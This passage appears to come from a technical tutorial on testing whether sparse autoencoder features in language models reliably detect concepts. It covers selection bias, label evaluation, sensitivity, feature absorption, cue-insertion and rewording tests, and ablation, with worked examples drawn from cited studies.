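Some concepts come in degrees, such as how much a passage reads like a story. For these, people can rate each passage on a scale, and the user can rank features by the correlation between their scores and the ratings. A rank correlation such as Spearman's uses only the order of the values, so a few huge activations can't dominate the result. However, most features score zero on most passages, and these tied scores can't reflect differences in the passages' ratings.

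A high correlation can easily reflect a difference in genre rather than a difference in degree. Suppose half the passages are news reports with an average rating of 2 and half are stories with an average of 4, and ratings within each genre have a standard deviation of 0.5. A feature that is active at 1 on every story and 0 on every report, perhaps because of quotation marks, has a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the ratings, but it can't distinguish a gripping story from a dull one. Checking the correlation within each genre would reveal this.

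A *sparse classifier* considers many features together. In logistic regression, the usual choice, the probability that a sentence expresses the concept is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \qquad z = b + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of feature *i*, $w_i$ its weight and *b* an offset. Training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to zero. The features with weights left over are the candidates. This method can find features that are weak alone but complement one another, which the other three methods would rank low.

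The classifier's weights can be misleading. When two features are near-duplicates, the classifier may keep either, so a zero weight doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. A negative weight may reflect only the choice of comparison texts. For example, if many of them are recipes, a classifier for changes of plan may give a cooking feature a negative weight. The penalty on weights also favours features with large activations, because a feature that scores 10 when active needs only a tenth of the weight of one that scores 1 to contribute the same amount. Putting the scores on a common scale before training helps correct this.

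### Why selection and testing need separate data

When a feature is chosen because it scores highest among many, part of its score is probably luck. If the scores of all 65,536 features were independent of the concept and of one another, the best AUC on 50 sentences with the concept and 50 without would still be about 0.75. On new sentences, that feature's expected AUC would be 0.5.

Wang and colleagues divided their data into selection, confirmation and test sets. To qualify, a feature had to be active often enough on its relation, and specific enough to that relation, in both the selection and confirmation sets. They fixed the features and the cut-offs before running the final tests.

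The three sets should not share any documents. If one speaker in a transcript always says "scrap that" before changing course, and all three sets include sentences from that transcript, a feature for the phrase will look like a reliable feature for changing course in every set.

### A worked case from fiction

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* combines several of these methods. Its researchers fine-tuned Ministral 3 14B, an open model, to write books, and trained a TopK SAE on its activations with 82,944 features, 64 of them active per token. The study's main text doesn't give the layer. They searched the dictionary for features of fiction writing in five stages:

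1. **Build a vocabulary.** A language model proposed short labels for recurring patterns in 3,600 generated samples. The researchers grouped similar labels by their embeddings and had a language model merge duplicates, which left 1,632.
2. **Retrieve features.** For each label, a language model marked the words in the samples that expressed it. The researchers ranked features by several weak signals, including how closely their activity matched the marked words and how selective it was. They accepted many false candidates at this stage to avoid missing good ones.
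3. **Rename the features.** A language model gave each candidate a new name based on the contexts that activated it and the labels that had led to it. Candidates that mostly followed formatting were dropped here.
4. **Test causal effects.** The researchers changed the feature's activity and measured the effect on the model's preference between two possible next tokens, one that fitted the proposed name and one that didn't.
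5. **Audit the activations.** They examined 408 stretches of text, or *traces*, with 49,420 tokens in all, and rejected or renamed features whose activity didn't fit their names.

One of the signals in the second stage estimates a feature's effect without changing the model. If *J* is the logit of the fitting token minus that of the other, and $z_i$ is the feature's activation, the estimate is

$$\Delta J_i \approx z_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}$$

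If a feature's activation is 3 and each extra unit of activation raises *J* by 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.6. This estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly with activation, so the researchers used it only to rank features.

Six features or feature families remained. The support score in the table is the average drop in *J* when the researchers removed the feature, so a positive score means the feature favoured the fitting token.

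| Final name, shortened | Traces | Mean support score | Traces in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Secret or uncanny investigation | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory paragraphs (a family) | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |

The first two results are fairly strong. If each trace independently had an even chance of favouring the expected token, 19 or more out of 24 would do so only about once in 300 attempts. The results for the secret-investigation feature and the explanatory family are close to an even split. The researchers acknowledge this, and they gave both cautious names.

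Even the strong results don't show that a feature would work as a detector. The conflict feature raised the model's preference for "conflict" over "peace" by 1.42 and for "threat" over "home" by 0.21, which shows that it influences vocabulary. But a feature can affect the next word without being active whenever a passage has high stakes. The description of the pipeline also doesn't mention separate texts for the later stages, so some of the support may come from choosing and testing features on the same samples. Someone building a detector could use the first three stages to find candidate features, then measure their precision and recall on new documents.

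### Labels written from the strongest examples

The standard way to label a feature is to run a large corpus through the model, collect the texts that activate the feature most, and ask a language model what they have in common. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies found that some of these labels were too broad or missed the feature's meaning, some failed to distinguish the feature from others, and some left out its effect on the model's output.

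A feature's strongest examples make it look better than it is because they are a small and unusual part of its activity. The next table describes an invented feature that is active on 1,000 sentences in a corpus.

| Highest activation | Sentences | Sentences that revise a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 4 to 8 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Below 4 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 163 | 16% |

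A language model that reads the top 20 sentences will almost certainly label the feature "revising a plan". A random 20 of the 1,000 would contain about three revisions, and the rest might show that the feature responds to any obstacle or any contrast between two options. Checking the label requires both samples, because the top examples suggest what the feature marks when it is strongly active and the random sample shows how much else it marks.

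A better check draws the same number of examples from each activation band and includes some sentences that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. In the invented case, the bands also help in choosing a threshold. A threshold of 8 gives 96 per cent precision but finds only 48 of the 163 revisions, while a threshold of 4 finds 123 with about 62 per cent precision.

The examples should also be long enough to show the concept, since an excerpt with only ten tokens on either side of "try another" may leave out the blocked route.

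Meng and colleagues tried to describe features without using examples. They added a feature's write direction to a language model's internal vectors and trained the model to describe it, using filtered Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. At layer 16 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, the model trained on the largest set gave descriptions that agreed with the existing labels for 56 per cent of the 1,000 features in the strictest broad test. At layer 53, the best figure was about 25 per cent. But these labels also come from strong examples, so agreement with them doesn't show that a description is right.

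### Predicting a feature's activity from its label

One way to check a label is to give it to a second language model, the judge, along with texts that the judge hasn't seen, and ask which of them should activate the feature. Wang and colleagues did this for 1,000 features in each dictionary, using four active and four inactive texts of 128 tokens per feature. Their score for feature *f* is the harmonic mean of two shares:

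$$I_f = \frac{2\,r_f^{+}\,r_f^{-}}{r_f^{+} + r_f^{-}}$$

Here $r_f^{+}$ is the share of active texts that match the label, and $r_f^{-}$ is the share of inactive texts that the judge correctly rejects. The score is 0 if both shares are 0.

If the judge matches 4 of the 4 active texts but rejects only 1 of the 4 inactive ones, the shares are 1 and 0.25, and the score is

$$I_f = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4$$

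An ordinary average would give 0.625. The harmonic mean penalises vague labels more heavily. For example, the label "any English text" matches every active text but also every inactive one, so it scores 0 instead of 0.5.

With only eight texts, one judgement can change a feature's score a lot. In the example, rejecting a second inactive text would raise the score from 0.4 to 0.67. This matters little for an average over 1,000 features, but anyone checking a single candidate should use far more texts.

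The difficulty of the test also depends on the inactive texts. If they have nothing to do with plans, a judge using the label "revising a plan" can reject them all, even if the feature responds to the word "wait". Sentences such as "Please wait by the entrance", which contain "wait" but no change of plan, make the test harder and are central to the later cue tests.

A label can score highly even when its feature has very poor recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts revise a plan, and a feature labelled "revising a plan" is active on only 20 of them and on no other texts. Every active text fits the label, but so do 80 of the 9,980 inactive texts. If a judge who makes no mistakes checks four randomly chosen inactive texts, the judge will reject all four about 97 per cent of the time. In those cases the label gets a perfect score, although the feature misses 80 per cent of the revisions.

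### Writing new texts to test recall

To look for missed cases, the user can have a language model write new texts that fit the label, then count how many activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared labels this way on three open models. The table gives the labels' generative accuracy, a score out of 100 for how well a label guides a model to write texts that activate the feature. Scores here are averaged over the two layers tested in each model.

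| Model | Default Neuronpedia label | Label by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Label by GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.4 | 44.7 | 44.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.9 | 31.6 | 26.9 | 40.1 |

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, wrote the default labels. Labels from stronger models did much better on two of the three models, so relabelling a short list of candidates is worthwhile before discarding any. SAEExplainer did best, but its training rewarded labels whose texts activated the feature, which is close to what this test measures.

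One example shows how a label can be too broad. For a feature at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, the default label described coding syntax and web development, and a text about an HTML button gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label mentioned the Dart programming language and several of its components, and a sentence full of those names gave an activation of 135.54. The test may therefore favour labels that list exact words, since a model asked to use those words will do so. A correct label that describes a meaning may score lower because it leaves the wording open.

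When a text fails to activate the feature, the problem could be the label or the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests features without using their labels. For each feature, the researchers took 15 short activating texts from a corpus of 2 million tokens: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten texts similar to these examples. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

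The main test used a dictionary of about a million features from layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, after removing those with too few examples and those that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so label scores are a weak predictor of how often a feature misses similar texts.

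People then checked whether the generated texts were the problem by comparing 102 texts with examples that activate the relevant features. They did not know where each text came from.

| Type of text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, but failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% rated indistinguishable from the examples, one text rated unrelated |
| Real activating text | 24 | 83% rated indistinguishable |
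| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All rated unrelated or weakly related |

The failed texts were almost as convincing as real ones, which supports attributing the failures to the features. But the sample is small, and one of the study's authors helped with the ratings.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of SAE that the researchers tested. Dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature for a rare concept, but that feature is somewhat less likely to respond every time the concept appears.

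These averages are probably optimistic for a detector of rare events. A feature needed at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens to enter the test, and the filters excluded 79 per cent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Sensitivity also differs from recall for a concept, because the new texts imitate texts that already activate the feature. If those texts all contain "wait", the imitations probably will too, and a feature that responds only to that word could get a perfect score. Measuring recall for the concept requires texts chosen because they express it.

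### Splitting, absorption and groups of features

A feature may miss cases because the dictionary has divided the concept among several narrower features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. This happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. A concept like changes of plan might split into features for changes of route, cancelled meetings and abandoned lines of argument. Each could detect its own part accurately, but none would detect the whole concept well.

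Feature absorption is harder to spot. A general feature for changes of plan may fail to fire on changes of route because a narrower feature fires instead. The general feature still fires on other changes of plan, so neither its label nor its top examples show the exception.

The sparsity penalty is lower with this arrangement. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for any change of plan and a change of route adds (0, 1), so a route change has the vector (1, 1). A general and a specific feature with those directions would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the loss is lower. If the general feature's encoder direction is (1, −1), its activation is 1 on other changes of plan and 0 on a change of route.

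The best place to look for absorption is in the labelled sentences that a candidate feature misses. If those sentences share a subject, such as travel, the user can search for a feature that is active on them but not on sentences without the concept. A group detector then puts each feature's scores on a common scale and takes the highest, so a match on any feature counts. Adding the scores suits features that each give weak evidence for the same cases.

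A group of features works better than a single feature when its members cover different cases and rarely fire where the concept is absent. If 20 of 5,000 sentences express a change of plan, and each added feature fires wrongly on a different 0.2 per cent of the other sentences, each one adds about 10 false positives.

| Detector | Correct matches | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
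| General feature | 12 | 10 | 60% | 55% |
| With a feature for routes | 17 | 20 | 85% | 46% |
| With a third feature | 18 | 30 | 90% | 38% |

The route feature is probably worth including, since it finds five more cases for ten more false alarms. The third feature finds only one more case for another ten false alarms. Choosing which features to put in a group is also a form of selection, so it too needs data separate from the test data.

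### How far features change between training runs

Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier research in which the overlap between standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30 per cent. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely, and propose a score that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other. For dictionaries *A* and *B* with *m* features each,

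$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are write directions and *M* is a one-to-one pairing of the features. The score is the average cosine similarity under the best possible pairing, ignoring signs. It is 1 if the dictionaries are the same except for the order, scale and sign of their features.

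On language model activations, TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. This score isn't directly comparable with the 30 per cent overlap, because the two figures measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a partner about 37 degrees away, or that 80 per cent have an exact partner and the rest have one at right angles. Song and colleagues also found that consistency varied with how often features were active, so the average is a poor guide to how consistent a feature for rare events is. Dictionaries with higher scores tended to have labels with more similar meanings.

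They also give a theoretical reason to expect stable features. If two dictionaries perfectly reconstruct suitably varied data using exactly *k* active features, and no two such combinations produce the same vector, the dictionaries must match apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly. In a small synthetic test with 16 true features and near-ideal conditions, TopK directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

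A detector is specific to one trained SAE, so anyone who retrains the SAE or switches to another has to search for features, set the threshold and run the tests again. If a second SAE is available for the same layer, a user can check the first detector by searching the second SAE independently and comparing the two detectors on the same sentences, which is more informative than comparing the features' directions. If the detectors agree on most changes of plan, the first feature is less likely to be an accident of training, although both could still be responding to the same cue rather than to the change of plan itself.

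### How stable a set of active features is

Even within one SAE, the set of active features can change when the wording changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether these sets behave like lists of properties. If they did, "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The researchers put up to five adjectives before a noun in 200 series of phrases and compared the features active on the noun itself. Their measure is the share of the original features that disappear:

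$$R = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

$F_0$ is the set of features active on the noun alone, and $F_0 \setminus F_k$ contains those no longer active when *k* adjectives precede it. If "shovel" activates 50 features and 35 of them remain active in "yellow shovel", then *R* is 15/50, or 0.3.

Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much the set of active features changed and how much people would say the concept had changed. A TopK SAE can't pass this test because any new active feature must replace another. Their measure also weights weak and strong activations equally, so a feature with a high threshold may be more stable than the whole set.

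The sets of active features matched human categories no better than the model's own vectors. The researchers grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how much their active features overlapped, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. In many settings, the best grouping by overlap was less accurate than the best grouping by whole vectors. Overlap also had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category. This is a reason for caution about searches based on graded ratings, although the experiment compared whole sets for single words, and a well-chosen feature could do better on full sentences.

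These results favour a group detector that counts a match when any member is active over one that requires several members to be active together. Suppose three features each have a 0.8 probability of staying active through a small change of wording, independently of one another. All three will stay active only 51 per cent of the time, while at least one will stay active 99 per cent of the time.

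## Testing whether a feature follows meaning or wording

A feature can respond only to the word "wait" even if it has a convincing label, strong examples and good results on labelled sentences. To rule this out, a user needs to check the three conditions given earlier on texts in which wording and meaning vary independently. The feature should activate on revisions of a plan, stay inactive when only their cues are present, and still activate when the revisions are reworded.

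### Words, concepts and propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *cat* or *election*, from propositions. A proposition combines concepts into a claim that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

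The same gap exists between the concept of revising a plan and the claim that somebody revised one:

| Sentence | Contains a usual cue | Involves the concept | States that someone revises a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please wait by the entrance." | Yes | No | No |
| "Snow fell all night, but they never thought of changing their route." | No | Yes | No |
| "If the pass closes, we'll take the coast road instead." | Yes | Yes | No |
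| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." | No | Yes | Yes |

A feature for the cues would be active on the first and third sentences, a feature for the concept on the last three, and a feature for the proposition only on the fourth. Someone searching a transcript for changes of plan usually wants only the fourth.

Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than propositions. Some features may correspond to propositions, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature. More plausibly, the model represents a proposition by combining representations of several concepts, and detecting how they combine would require a separate method. A realistic aim for a single feature is therefore to find sentences that involve a concept. A person or a language model can then discard the sentences where the concept is negated or hypothetical.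 These false matches are worth counting separately from errors caused by cues, because a second reading easily removes them.

Chalmers also points out that a feature can mark something the model is doing instead of something the text is about. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for sycophancy is active when the model flatters, and a model can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy. A feature found in a model's own written reasoning might be active when the model is about to change course, but not when it reads about a hiker changing course. If the user wants to find other people's changes of plan, the test texts should therefore describe those.

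### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested features for reasoning in general, but their method is easy to apply to features for changes of plan. They ran it in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, collection of reasoning texts and ranking measure. The 14 main configurations cover Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B at three layers each and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at one. The researchers cut all texts to 64 tokens and compared each reasoning collection with general web text. In each configuration they kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. These features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated reasoning texts from web text fairly well.

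For each feature, the researchers then found the single tokens, pairs and triples with the highest mean activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into web text in eight different ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text, or adding a pair with the words that often precede it. Three tokens make up less than 5 per cent of a 64-token text. For each method, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, then classified the feature by the largest effect across the eight methods.

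| Largest effect of insertion | Features in the 14 main configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features showed at least a small effect, depending on the configuration. The range was 43 to 96 per cent in the other eight configurations, which used three more models and two other ranking measures.

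However, if activations followed a bell curve, a small effect (a d of 0.2) would mean that an altered text scores higher than an unaltered one only 56 per cent of the time. For a large effect (a d of 0.8), the figure would be 71 per cent. If only large effects are counted, a few words could activate between 23 and 66 per cent of features in the main configurations.

Of the 14 main configurations, layer 22 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics texts was the most resistant to token insertion, which had no real effect on 55 of the 100 features. Insertion still raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 that the features reached on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the averages probably match mainly because of a minority of features with very large activations. Putting tokens at the start worked best for about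 70 per cent of the features in this configuration. No earlier text can affect the activation on those tokens, which suggests that the tokens themselves caused it.

This test is less informative for concepts that people express in a few fixed words. Inserting "Golden Gate" into a text about cooking would activate even a feature that follows the meaning "Golden Gate Bridge", because the text would then mention the bridge. Similarly, inserting "we changed our minds" adds a change of plan to the text as well as a cue. The test is most informative with words such as "wait", which have common uses unrelated to the concept.

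### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that passed the insertion test could still depend on longer patterns, such as the phrasing of step-by-step instructions. For these, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. They examined up to 20 features per configuration, as follows:

1. Gemini reads the feature's strongest tokens and several reasoning texts that activate it, and proposes a pattern that the feature might be responding to.
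2. It writes five texts that have this pattern but contain no reasoning. It also rewords some of the reasoning texts that activate the feature most, keeping their content, to produce five more candidates.
3. The researchers measure the feature's highest activation on each new text. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if it exceeds half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. A reworded text counts as a false negative if it stays below 5 per cent of that maximum.
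4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, or until there are three false positives and three false negatives.
5. Gemini reviews the results and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations passed, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features examined in the other configurations passed either.

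One feature that failed the test is at layer 22 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. The texts that activated it most strongly included a solution to a math problem about how many stickers a girl had left after giving some away. Gemini proposed that the feature responds to a first-person style with words such as "effectively", "thoroughly" and "first". The feature was also strongly active on a text in that style about stocking a break room with coffee. When Gemini reworded the sticker problem without the first person or those words, the feature was close to inactive, although the arithmetic was the same.

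### What the theorem adds

The theorem of Ma and colleagues, by which an L1 penalty keeps a stable cue and drops varied phrasing, gives a reason to expect such features. For a varied part of strength *b* spread at random over *n* directions, the share of its squared length, or *energy*, that survives a penalty of λ is on average at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u} \qquad \text{with} \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

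where φ(*u*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*, and *u* is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate. As *n* grows, the coordinates shrink but the cut-off stays the same, and fewer of them survive.

The next table uses a penalty ratio λ/*b* of 0.5. Its last column comes from an exact formula that appears in the proof.

| Dimensions of the varied part | *u* | Upper bound on energy kept | Exact average |
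|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue is as strong as the varied part, it keeps 75 per cent of its activation in every row. Comparing reasoning with other text would then detect almost only the cue.

The result for TopK is less severe. With *K* active features, the share of energy kept is at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\left(2\log(2n) + 2\right)$$

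A dictionary with 128 active features can keep most of a varied part with 144 dimensions, if other content doesn't need those features. Even if the varied part filled all 4,096 dimensions of a residual stream, the bound would let the dictionary keep up to 63 per cent of its energy, though it would actually keep about 20 per cent on average. TopK therefore favours the cue less strongly than the L1 table suggests.

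Keeping the varied part wouldn't by itself produce a good detector, because the energy would be spread over many features whose activity changes with the wording. A single detector still needs a direction that all the wordings share, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

### How much the negative result proves

None of the 248 features passed, but the test was designed to be hard to pass. Gemini had up to 50 attempts to produce false positives and 50 to produce false negatives, and needed only three successes of each kind. A feature with a 90 per cent chance of withstanding each attempt, independently of the others, would still have about a 79 per cent chance of yielding three of both.

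Most features failed much faster than that. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give figures, 75 per cent met the stopping rule within two rounds, and only three lasted all ten. The rule requires at least three successes in ten attempts of each kind, so the features that met it so quickly were easy to mislead.

A counterexample shows that a feature can make an error, but not how often it does. Gemini had access to what activated each feature and wrote texts to exploit it, so those texts can be unusual. Few documents contain a paragraph about coffee supplies packed with "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly", and a feature that fails on such a paragraph could still have good precision on ordinary transcripts. Someone building a detector needs an error rate on natural text, and counterexamples are most useful for choosing which kinds of text to include when measuring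 it.

The counterexamples are also open to question. One false positive describes how the writer will review a novel, with steps for identifying the author's aims and considering the themes. Many readers would call that planning, if not reasoning. One feature was active on a text that multiplied 63 by 400 in two steps. What seems to be the corresponding rewording leaves out the steps and says only that patterns such as powers of ten make multiplication easier, so a reasoning feature could correctly be inactive on it.

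The choice of candidates also limits the result. Comparing written reasoning with general web text will favour features for style, as will any comparison of dissimilar collections. At each of the six Gemma-3 layers, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. The overlap should have been larger if the rankings had mainly picked out features for reasoning. A search with better-matched comparison texts might have found better candidates, and Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to the features they selected.

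Most importantly, Ma and colleagues report no positive control, that is, a feature already known to follow a meaning. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for errors in code would be a good example to follow, since it responds to errors and not just misspellings. If a feature of that quality also failed their procedure, their result of zero would be stronger evidence about the procedure than about reasoning features. If it passed, the result would be much more convincing.

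Anyone who repeats the test for changes of plan should also test a feature from the same dictionary for something easier to verify, such as a well-known place. The study gives strong reason to distrust a feature chosen only by contrast and labelled from its top examples, but much weaker reason to think that no single feature can follow a meaning.

### Removing the cues, and keeping only the cues

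Wang and colleagues measured error rates on fixed sets of texts, which is closer to what a detector needs. For each of their five relations, including backtracking, a language model wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words. The researchers used 400 to find and confirm features and held back 100. They then had the language model write two new versions of each of the 100:

- The *cue-free* version keeps the relation, the general topic and the approximate length, but has new people, events and sentence structure and none of the listed cues.
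- The *cue-only* version keeps the topic, people and setting but removes the relation. It contains words on which the selected features of the two token-level dictionaries had been active.

A reviewer who didn't know which dictionary was involved rejected failed rewrites before any scoring.

A feature from a passage-level dictionary, which is trained on the average state of a passage, detected 66 per cent of the passages with cue-free backtracking. The features from both token-level dictionaries detected under 5 per cent. With 100 passages, the true figure for the passage-level feature could plausibly be from 56 to 75 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap. One of the token-level dictionaries, called Temporal because its training encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features, had the highest recall on the original passages, so testing on those alone would have made it look the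 best.

Wang and colleagues also average cue-free recall and cue-only rejection over the five relations. A detector that ignores the text scores 50 per cent on this average. For example, if it flags a random 30 per cent of passages, its recall is 30 per cent and its rejection rate is 70 per cent.

| Dictionary | Average of cue-free recall and cue-only rejection |
|---|---|
| Token-level, Temporal | 25.9% |
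| Token-level, BatchTopK | 46.6% |
| A detector that ignores the text | 50% |
| Passage-level, three versions that also predict the next passage | 59.2% to 64.0% |

A score below 50 per cent means the features flagged more cue-only passages than cue-free ones, as features that detect particular words would. The three passage-level versions scored above chance but were still far from reliable.

The design probably favours the passage-level dictionaries. The rewrites removed or kept words linked to the token-level features, while the passage-level features may depend on cues that nobody looked for, such as a general vocabulary of obstacles and delays. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test around the token-level features' words, but argue that people searching for reasoning will often meet passages without such words. That justifies using the cue-free test to measure recall,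 but a fair comparison of false alarms would require finding each feature's strongest tokens and building its cue-only texts around them.

Rewriting everything at once also makes failures hard to explain. If a feature is inactive on a passage without the cue "wait", the reason could be the missing word, the new setting or the different sentence structure. Smaller changes help to separate these causes. For example, a user can remove only the cue from "Wait, the bridge is closed. Let's take the ferry" to get "The bridge is closed. Let's take the ferry". Another version could keep "Wait" and change everything else. If the feature is inactive only when "Wait" is removed, the missing word is the cause.

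Rewording a random sample of the revisions that the feature detects is a better test than rewording only those with the highest activations. An extreme activation usually depends partly on the exact wording, so almost any change will reduce it. If a feature detects 40 of 50 revisions and still detects 34 of those 40 after rewording, it has kept 85 per cent of its matches. Rewording the ten it missed is also useful, because a feature that gains as many matches as it loses is unstable, even though its recall hasn't changed.

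### Translation and change of genre

Translation changes the words but keeps the events described, so it is a demanding test of whether a feature follows meaning. A user can translate the labelled sentences, both those that describe a change of plan and those that do not, and compare recall and false alarms in each language. Chalmers mentions research on editing facts in a language model in which the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A detector that relied on only one of these words would miss the concept in the other language.

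A feature may fail in another language for several reasons. It may follow English cues, or it may follow the concept but only in English text. Andrylie and colleagues found that some features mark a particular language so reliably that counting them identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard program for the task. A dictionary could likewise have separate features for changes of plan in English and in Thai, and a search with Thai examples would find the Thai one. The language model may also understand Thai poorly. Asking it whether the Thai sentences describe a change of plan is a quick check.

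A feature can pass the translation test without following the intended meaning. "Wait" has equivalents in other languages, and a feature for the idea of waiting could be active on all of them. The cue-only sentences, which contain the cue word but not the intended meaning, therefore need translating too. If the feature is active on "Please wait by the entrance" in both English and French, it follows the idea of waiting instead of the intended meaning. The threshold also needs checking on background text in each language, because the same sentence can have many more tokens in one language than in another, which gives a feature more chances to produce a false positive.

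Changing the genre tests whether a feature depends on style. The same decision to postpone a launch could appear in a novel, a text message, meeting minutes or a legal notice. Suppose a feature found in written reasoning detects 45 of 50 changes of plan in that genre and 40 of 50 in conversations, but only 12 of 50 in meeting minutes, where a change might read "The committee moved the launch to May". The feature probably responds to people thinking aloud. It may still be useful for conversation transcripts, but not for meeting minutes.

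The test set also needs texts from each genre that cover similar subjects but contain no change of plan. Otherwise, a feature that is active on every passage from a novel will seem to detect changes of plan in novels with perfect recall.

### What removing features adds

The tests so far concern what makes a feature active. Chalmers calls this *information* and contrasts it with *use*, the effect that an internal state has on later processing and behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how much each contributes to what a state represents, and many theories now draw on both. Researchers study use by changing a feature and observing what the language model does. *Ablation* sets features to zero, and *steering* adds a feature's write direction to the residual stream.

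Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used ablation to study narrativity, the degree to which a text has the qualities of a story. Their narrativity score, from 1 to 5, is the average of ratings for three properties: characters who act and experience things, an ordered sequence of events, and a vivid world. A language model rated 13,530 short texts from 18 genres. The researchers selected every feature whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings, then tested these features on 394 other texts rated by people.

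Ablating the features made the models worse at predicting the next token. The researchers tested whether this effect was greater for texts with higher narrativity, and repeated the test with ten random feature sets of the same size.

| Model | Features selected | Share of all features | Correlation between damage and narrativity | Same, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 695 | 0.2% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
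| Gemma-2-2B | 2,529 | 0.6% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,211 | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The models therefore use something in these features when they process stories. But the correlation would probably be high even if all the features marked wording. The researchers had selected features that are more active on narrative texts, so setting them to zero changes those texts' vectors more. A set of features for quotation marks, past tenses and names could produce the same pattern.

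Comparison with random sets of equal size doesn't rule this out. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on most texts, so removing 1,211 random ones may change very little, whereas the selected features must be active on many texts to correlate with the ratings. Random sets matched for how often and how strongly their features are active would make a better comparison. A set of features for story-like wording would be better still, since the question is whether the selected features do anything that those features don't.

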